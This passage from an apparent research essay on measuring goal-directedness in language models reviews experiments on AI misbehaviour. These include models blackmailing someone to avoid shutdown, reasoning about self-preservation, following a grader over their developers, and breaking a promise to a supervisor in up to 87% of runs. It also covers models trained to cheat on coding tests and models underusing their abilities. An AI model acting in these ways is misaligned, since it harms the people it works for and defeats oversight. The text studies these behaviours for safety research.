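Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", were the least resilient in all four models and disappeared after about one to four rounds. To measure their effect, the researchers used only continuations in which the idea never came back. Removing these sentences changed the distribution of outcomes by a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. For an outcome that happens half the time, that is a shift of about 2 to 4 percentage points. Sentences that formed a plan had larger effects.

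The comparison is weaker than it looks because some of the difference between the two kinds of sentence comes from the filter. A response that ends in blackmail will nearly always contain a plan for it, so keeping only continuations without such a plan removes most of the blackmail by construction. The same isn't true of self-preservation, because a model can blackmail someone without mentioning it.

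The very small values also need an explanation, because noise alone would produce a divergence of about 0.01 between two sets of 100 continuations if the outcome at these points was evenly balanced. The researchers probably either pooled results from many sentences or measured many of the effects at points where the outcome was already close to certain and no sentence could have made much difference.

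Macar and colleagues describe this as a null finding, not as proof that self-preservation plays no part. Removing the sentences leaves the emails about the shutdown in the prompt. And if the models could reach blackmail by several routes, any single reason would have little effect, just as a single token has little effect in a model that recovers.

The researchers also inserted sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to stop. Some were handwritten, some came from other models, and some came from the same model in a different context. For comparison, they resampled at the same point until the model itself wrote a sentence with the intended meaning. The table shows what happened in the 128 characters after the insertion in the blackmail scenario.

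| Source of the inserted sentence | No effect | Acknowledged, same plan | Plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% |
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% |
| Same model, different context | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% |
| Resampled at the same point | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% |

Sentences inserted from outside changed the immediate plan more than 60% of the time, but most had almost no effect on the final rate of blackmail. We would expect this from a model that returns to an outcome after a disturbance, but some of the changed plans may have been different ways of doing the same thing. Resampled sentences changed the plan only slightly more often but had much larger effects on the outcome, and some eliminated blackmail. Any tendency to return was therefore easy to overcome with a sentence the model would have written itself. Without a reference model, we also can't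 tell how much of the stability was recovery and how much came from a prompt that steers almost any model towards blackmail.

### A handover test with hints

The same paper contains an experiment very close to the handover test. In place of two models, it used one reasoning model with and without a hint in its prompt, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. Macar and colleagues found 40 multiple-choice questions where a hint towards a wrong answer made that answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they took a response that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied its first sentence into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 continuations, then did the same with its first two sentences, and so on.

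The share of continuations with the hinted answer usually rose gradually, and no single sentence accounted for the rise. The researchers concluded that the hint biases many small decisions and that the effects accumulate. As evidence, they found that the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint, so the model probably had fewer opportunities to correct itself.

But the identity applies only to an average over all the hinted responses, and the researchers chose ones that ended in the hinted answer. Suppose a hint raises the share of that answer from 20% to 40%. The average curve would climb from 20% to 40% over all the hinted responses, but from 20% to nearly 100% over only those that ended in the hinted answer, and most of that larger rise would come from the selection. Responses that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would also show a rising curve. Comparing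 the two curves would show how much of the gradual rise was due to the hint.

Another experiment in the paper avoids this problem. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview a job candidate, based on CVs that were identical except for names suggesting different genders and ethnicities. The researchers generated 500 responses for each version and sampled one continuation from each sentence, the design with many positions and few continuations. They then grouped similar sentences and estimated how much each group raised or lowered the chance of an interview.

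Sentence groups that were more common for Black women than for white men tended to affect the decision more positively, with a correlation of 0.25. Multiplying a group's difference in frequency by its effect on the decision gives the sentence-level equivalent of a local gain. The correlation is weak, but it suggests that an overall difference in decisions can come from many small differences in what the model writes.

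### When good local choices rarely succeed

Local gains can also be large when the outcome is rare. Suppose an answer is correct only if all 20 of its steps are correct. At each step, the model picks the correct option 80% of the time, whereas uniform choice would pick it 50% of the time. The model strongly favours success at each step, but only 1.2% of its answers are correct.

With the model's own text and continuations, the gains over uniform choice add up to 8.6 points, seven times the model's success rate. All 20 choices are necessary, so the test counts the same success many times. The repair example had the opposite problem, because one good choice out of ten was enough and each therefore seemed to matter very little. If the continuations are sampled by uniform choice instead, the total falls to the correct 1.2 points.

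Choosing positions with intermediate success rates makes the result look even better. In this example, prefixes with a success rate between 25% and 75% have gains of 10 to 24 points. But the model has to get 14 steps right before it reaches such a prefix, and 96% of its answers never reach one.

A model can have positive gains throughout its answers and still do much worse than the reference model. Suppose the trained model succeeds 30% of the time with method X and 20% with method Y, while the reference model succeeds 25% of the time with X and 90% with Y. The trained model always picks X, and the reference model picks Y nine times in ten. When continuations are sampled from the trained model, it gains 9 percentage points over the reference model's choices by picking X, and another 5 by carrying out X better. Yet it succeeds only 30% of the time overall, compared with 83.5% for the reference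 model. Picking X makes sense for a model that usually fails with Y, but only the reference model's continuations show how much the trained model loses by being worse at Y.

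## Does a positive result show that the model has the goal?

A positive local gain means that the model gives more probability than the comparator to tokens that lead to the objective more often. Several different processes could produce it:

- The model has the goal and chooses tokens according to where it expects them to lead.
- Training strengthened a habit that usually went with success, and the model follows it whether or not it helps at this position.
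- The model imitates text by competent writers, whose next word usually leads somewhere useful.
- The model pursues a different objective that happens to rank the tokens in the same order.

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same model. The difference between them matters because they predict different behaviour in situations the test didn't cover.

### Habits and imitation

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning doesn't automatically make a system care about reward. A reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and these need not involve any thought of reward. Training also can't separate things that always occur together. If the goal is the only red object in the environment, a system that heads for red objects earns as much reward as one that heads for the goal.

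*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known video game example. Researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. A rollout test on those levels would have found a large local gain for collecting the coin, but the same choices might have had no gain on a level with the coin somewhere else.

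Language models can learn similar habits. The reasoning model that opened every answer with "Alright" used the word far more often than its effect on success could easily explain. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes another possible case. The agent, GPT-OSS-20B, had to reach a goal square in a grid that also contained a key. The key was useless because there was no door, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs. The agent made few poor moves, but three-quarters of them went towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

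Everitt and colleagues summarise how psychologists separate goal-directed behaviour, which depends on the value of its outcome, from habit, which is relatively insensitive to that value. A researcher can therefore change the stated goal and see whether the model's choices change to suit it. Suppose the prompt now asks for a plausible but wrong solution, for use in a teaching exercise, and the three tokens A, B and C lead to one 30%, 50% and 70% of the time. The researcher has to sample new continuations to estimate these rates, because the request is part of the prefix. If the model still gives A a probability of 0.6, its local gain over uniform choice is −0.10 for the new goal. That would suggest a habit, but a fixed preference for correct answers, whatever the prompt asks for, would give the same result.

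Imitation is the most likely explanation for a base model's gain over uniform choice. If its training text contains more sound working than unsound, a model that only predicts text will tend to favour tokens that lead to correct answers. Comparing the trained model with the base model instead of with uniform choice removes this part of the gain, but may leave another part that also comes from imitation. Reinforcement learning could teach a model to write more like a textbook and less like a forum post, and textbooks contain fewer mistakes. The trained model would then show a gain over the base model even if it had only learned which kind of writer to imitate. In that case, we would expect the gain to be smaller at prefixes that already read like a textbook.

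### Another objective with the same ranking

The three-token example can show how easily a second objective fits the same choices. Suppose the researcher counts how many of the saved continuations are under 500 words, whether or not they are correct.

| Token | Model's probability | Reference model's probability | Correct | Under 500 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
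| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

When the goal is brevity, the average value is 0.70 under the model's probabilities, 0.60 under uniform choice and 0.64 under the reference model's probabilities. The local gains are therefore 0.10 and 0.06, the same as for correct answers. The fitted β is also the same, because adding 0.10 to every value cancels out when the probabilities are rescaled. Nothing at this prefix can show whether the model favours correct answers or short ones.

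With enough prefixes where the two objectives rank the tokens differently, both can go into one fit:

p(a) ∝ p_ref(a) × exp(β₁ × Q_correct(a) + β₂ × Q_short(a))

Fitting two objectives together takes more data than fitting one. If their values have a correlation of 0.9 across candidates, estimating β₁ with the same precision takes about five times as many positions. Sampling noise can also bias the estimates. If the values for correctness are noisier than those for brevity, some of the effect of correctness will appear in the coefficient for brevity.

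Brevity is only one possible decoy, and researchers can test only the objectives they think of. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly argues that, for an AI system that might seek reward, several related motives are about as plausible as reward-seeking, or more so.

Sampling also cannot distinguish between objectives that give every continuation the same score. If an automatic grader never makes a mistake, for example, "give the correct answer" and "give the answer the grader will accept" score every text identically.

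### Why a null result is ambiguous too

Rollouts measure how often each token actually leads to a correct answer, but the model has to choose using the information it has at the time. Suppose it gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 because it expects them to succeed 30%, 50% and 70% of the time. If the real rates are 70%, 50% and 30%, its local gain over uniform choice is −0.10. The gain is +0.10 under the model's own expectations, since it is pursuing correct answers but has misjudged which tokens lead to them.

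The grid-world study tried to measure this kind of mistake. GPT-OSS-20B saw the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time. It made optimal moves 97% of the time on 7 by 7 grids, 79% on 15 by 15 grids, and 67% in mazes with only one route to the goal. Rotating the grid, reflecting it, or swapping the start with the goal made no significant difference, which is evidence against a simple habit such as moving right.

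To look for the agent's internal map, the researchers then trained a probe to predict the contents of each square from the model's activations just before it began to reason. The probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. Even on the largest grids, its predicted positions for the agent and the goal were less than two squares off on average. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were poor on the real grid were optimal on the decoded map.

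This percentage is hard to interpret without a baseline. On an open grid, two of the four directions usually bring the agent closer to the goal, so even a map with random positions would make nearly half of all moves look optimal. The decoded maps also matched the agent's moves less well overall than the real grids did (about 83% compared with 87%). The researchers think this is because they reduced each blurred position to a single square. Allowing up to ten candidate squares improved the match, but also made it easier for a move to count as optimal.

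Some of the mistakes in a decoded map may also come from the probe rather than the model. When the researchers edited the activations to match a grid in which the agent or the goal had moved, the agent's choices changed only if they edited every layer at once, and only at certain tokens. The maps may well explain some of the poor moves, but the study doesn't show that they caused them.

The same problem would affect a probe for candidate values. Yang and colleagues trained theirs to predict real success rates, so it picks out accurate information. If the model's expectations were mistaken, the probe would be less accurate, and the researcher would see only a weak signal.

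### When the model has the information but doesn't use it

False beliefs don't explain every poor choice. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B in a 9 by 9 grid with a key and a locked door. In three cases they describe, the model chose a direction that it correctly reported was blocked by a wall.

To measure such mismatches, the researchers estimated two things. Probes gave a probability for each state the agent might believe it was in, and a separate model inferred from the agent's past moves how much it valued each state. They defined

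belief–action gap = max over moves a of E[value after a] − E[value after the move made]

where E averages over the believed states. A gap of zero means that the agent made the best move given its apparent beliefs and values. Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 when the researchers made the model choose immediately to 0.268 after it had reasoned. The decoded beliefs became less precise over the same period, so better knowledge of the state probably doesn't explain the improvement.

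The fall in the gap is uncertain because the researchers fitted different values before and after reasoning. The values fitted before reasoning predicted only 29% of new moves, compared with 25% for guessing, while those fitted afterwards predicted 45%. The gap may have narrowed partly because the second set of values described the agent better.

The study's evidence on timing is more useful for the token test. The researchers stopped the model at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move. Its choice typically settled about halfway through, and when the text later announced a decision, the choice had usually settled hundreds of tokens earlier. A near-zero local gain late in the reasoning might therefore mean only that the model had already decided.

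The model's preferences could also get worse without any change in what it reported. In 66 of 161 switches from an optimal move to a poor one, the model answered all six questions about its current situation correctly. These answers came from separate queries, so the same information may not have guided the choice. But a correct report isn't enough to predict a good move.

### Ability and willingness

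A model can also miss a goal because it doesn't make full use of abilities it has. Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness as the share of its achievable improvement over random behaviour that a model actually obtains:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result with the model's abilities − random result)

In the three-token example, the equivalent ratio is one half.

In one of their block-stacking tasks, the model was given three to five blocks and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them, without being told their heights. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error of about 10%. The researchers tested how well the model could measure in a separate task, where it had to estimate the height of a single block. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always picked the two blocks that seemed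 tallest.

With four blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall, a random pair averages 15 cm and the tallest pair averages 17 cm. If a model could measure well enough to average 16.8 cm but its towers averaged 16.2 cm, it would have gained 1.2 cm over random choice out of a possible 1.8 cm, for a score of about 0.67.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, and all of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. GPT-4o could build a specified tower almost perfectly, but did no better than the other models when it also had to plan the tower.

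These results come from models that are now well out of date. The researchers left out reasoning models because those models often invented the environment's replies. There doesn't seem to be a published replication on newer models.

Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told in the prompt to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, it did much worse than its measuring ability allowed.

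A model can score poorly on the stated goal because it is consistently pursuing a different one, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that it lacks goals. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short, which would conflict with measuring the same block ten times.

The token test can't detect that a model is underusing an ability if the underuse lowers the value of every continuation equally. For example, a model might be able to check its work but never do so, whichever token it starts from. The missing check would then look like a lack of ability. To test for this, a researcher could give the model the finished working and ask it to look for mistakes. If it finds them reliably, it had the ability but didn't use it in the original answers.

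### Changing what the model believes

When two goals lead to the same text, a researcher can try to change what the model believes about one of them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) uses this approach to test whether models do what they expect a grader to reward, even when users or developers want something else. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, ran the study with OpenAI.

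The researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred single quotation marks in Python code and OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The measure is the difference in behaviour between the copies:

grader gap = rate of single quotes (grader prefers single, leadership double) − rate of single quotes (grader prefers double, leadership single)

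A positive gap means that the model's style follows what it believes the grader wants, even if that belief is false. Continuations alone could not reveal this motive, because the choice of quotation mark doesn't affect whether the program works. With correctness as the objective, both tokens would have nearly the same value and the local gain would be about zero.

The documents have to mention both parties because a model can apply a belief about one to the other. In early experiments, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which EU law required a certain coding style. The model adopted the style because it inferred that the leadership must support EU law, so it was still trying to please the leadership.

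The documents described preferences without showing any model acting on them, so imitation is a less likely explanation. Putting the information in the prompt would have been simpler, but when the prompt stated the grader's preference, the models sometimes treated it as a trap and chose the other side.

### What the reward-seeking experiments found

Højmark and colleagues tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 reasoning model saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models' choices increasingly favoured the grader as training went on. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership. The trend towards the grader was clear on short Python tasks but mixed on two of the four main evaluations.

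The researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it could not complete its task without the tool. The table shows how often each version broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
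| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

For the early version, both rates were well below the rate before the documents, probably because the documents drew attention to honesty in general. With only one copy, researchers could easily have mistaken this drop for a change in motive. Comparing the copies largely removes the effect, as long as it is similar in both.

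The late version's behaviour is some evidence against Turner's view that reward would not be a trained system's main goal. But Turner did not analyse systems that start from a pretrained language model, and the result covers only a few kinds of task.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of another model to please the user, the grader or the leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly showed which party each version was trained to please every time. On the other three evaluations, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The original model had also favoured the grader, and the training did move it towards the user. A change in the gap from one version of a model to another is therefore easier to interpret than the size of the gap in a single version.

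Another check used models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. This training raised the average grader gap on one style choice from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. Højmark and colleagues say the smaller rise matches Redwood's view that Kimi K2.5 had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

In *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, members of the team discuss several limits of the method. The results come from retrained copies, and the team didn't check broadly whether the documents had changed anything else. On harder tasks, the models often failed to recall the new information, which could make a reward-seeking model look indifferent. Training on documents can also produce unexpected beliefs. When the team tried to teach one model that it would lose abilities if it scored too highly on a benchmark, the model sometimes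 concluded that it had already lost them.

The method also can't show why a model wants to please the grader. The model might value approval for its own sake, or it might want to avoid changes that would interfere with some other goal. The post suggests changing the model's beliefs about whether graders have any power over its long-term goals. If the model seeks approval only to protect those goals, it should stop once it believes graders have no such power.

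A variant that takes less work would fit the token test well. The researcher could insert a sentence about the two preferences into the model's reasoning, then compare the next-token probabilities with those after a sentence stating the opposite. The inserted text should state a preference without recommending a choice. When Okcu and colleagues added a sentence asserting that the model's second-choice move was correct, the model usually switched to it. This shows how strongly the text can influence a choice, but it is little evidence of what the model was trying to achieve.

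### Is there a fact about what the goal is?

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any of these methods could reveal a model's goal as an objective property. On Dennett's view, which also underlies MEG, a goal only has to help predict behaviour, and several goals may do so in different contexts. They conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness describes how well a system fits the framework a researcher has chosen.

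The main alternative is to treat a goal as an internal state that causes behaviour, an idea Rajcic and Søgaard trace to the philosopher Donald Davidson. On this view, it makes sense to look for goals inside a model. Rajcic and Søgaard raise two objections. First, different systems, or different parts of one system, could implement the same goal in completely different ways, so a probe that works on one may fail on another. Second, goals may depend partly on the outside world. A mouse could learn to find cheese by looking for something yellow, without any internal representation of cheese.

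They support the first objection with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 small classifiers on one of two tasks, then trained another classifier to tell from the weights which task each had learned, but it did no better than chance. However, a network's weights determine what it does, so if the two groups behaved differently, the weights must have contained the information. The experiment shows only that the second classifier couldn't find it. Probing activations, as in the grid-world study, is also easier because it involves examining one model as it runs instead of comparing the weights of many.

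The grid-world researchers combine the two views by using internal evidence to help interpret behaviour. Højmark and colleagues also combine them. They define reward-seeking partly by what the model represents, but measure it by changing the model's beliefs and observing its behaviour.

People who share Dennett's view and people who think of goals as internal causes can both accept that A leads to success more often than C and that the model prefers A. They can also accept that the late version of o3 broke more promises when its documents described a grader that rewarded finished tasks. Their disagreement matters when two explanations make the same predictions under every possible test. On Dennett's view, there may then be nothing left to discover, while people who think of goals as internal causes would keep looking inside the model.

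### Controls

Four controls can narrow down the explanations for a positive gain. Each can change the candidate values as well as the model's preferences, so the researcher should sample new continuations after any change to the prompt or the model. Imitation is the hardest explanation to rule out, because a model that could accurately imitate a goal-directed writer in every situation would pass all four controls. We could still say that such a model lacked the goal, but only under the internal view.

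In the table, the goal is to give the correct answer when the prompt asks for one, and the different objective is brevity.

| Control | Goal | Habit | Imitation | Different objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the stated goal, for example by asking for a wrong answer | Preference moves to tokens that serve the new goal | Preference stays with the same tokens | Preference moves if similar requests were common in the training text | Preference stays with tokens that lead to short answers |
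| Score decoy objectives at prefixes where the rankings differ | Correctness predicts the choices best | The token itself predicts the choices better than its value does | The base model's probabilities predict most of the choices | Brevity predicts the choices best |
| Vary the stakes by changing how much a correct answer matters | Gain rises with the stakes if the model was not already doing its best | Little change | Gain rises if writers in the training text took more care when more was at stake | Little change unless the prompt also affects the value of brevity |
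| Alter beliefs about which approach leads to a correct answer | Preference follows the new belief, even if it is false | Little change | Little change if the new documents show nobody acting on the belief | Little change unless the belief also concerns length |
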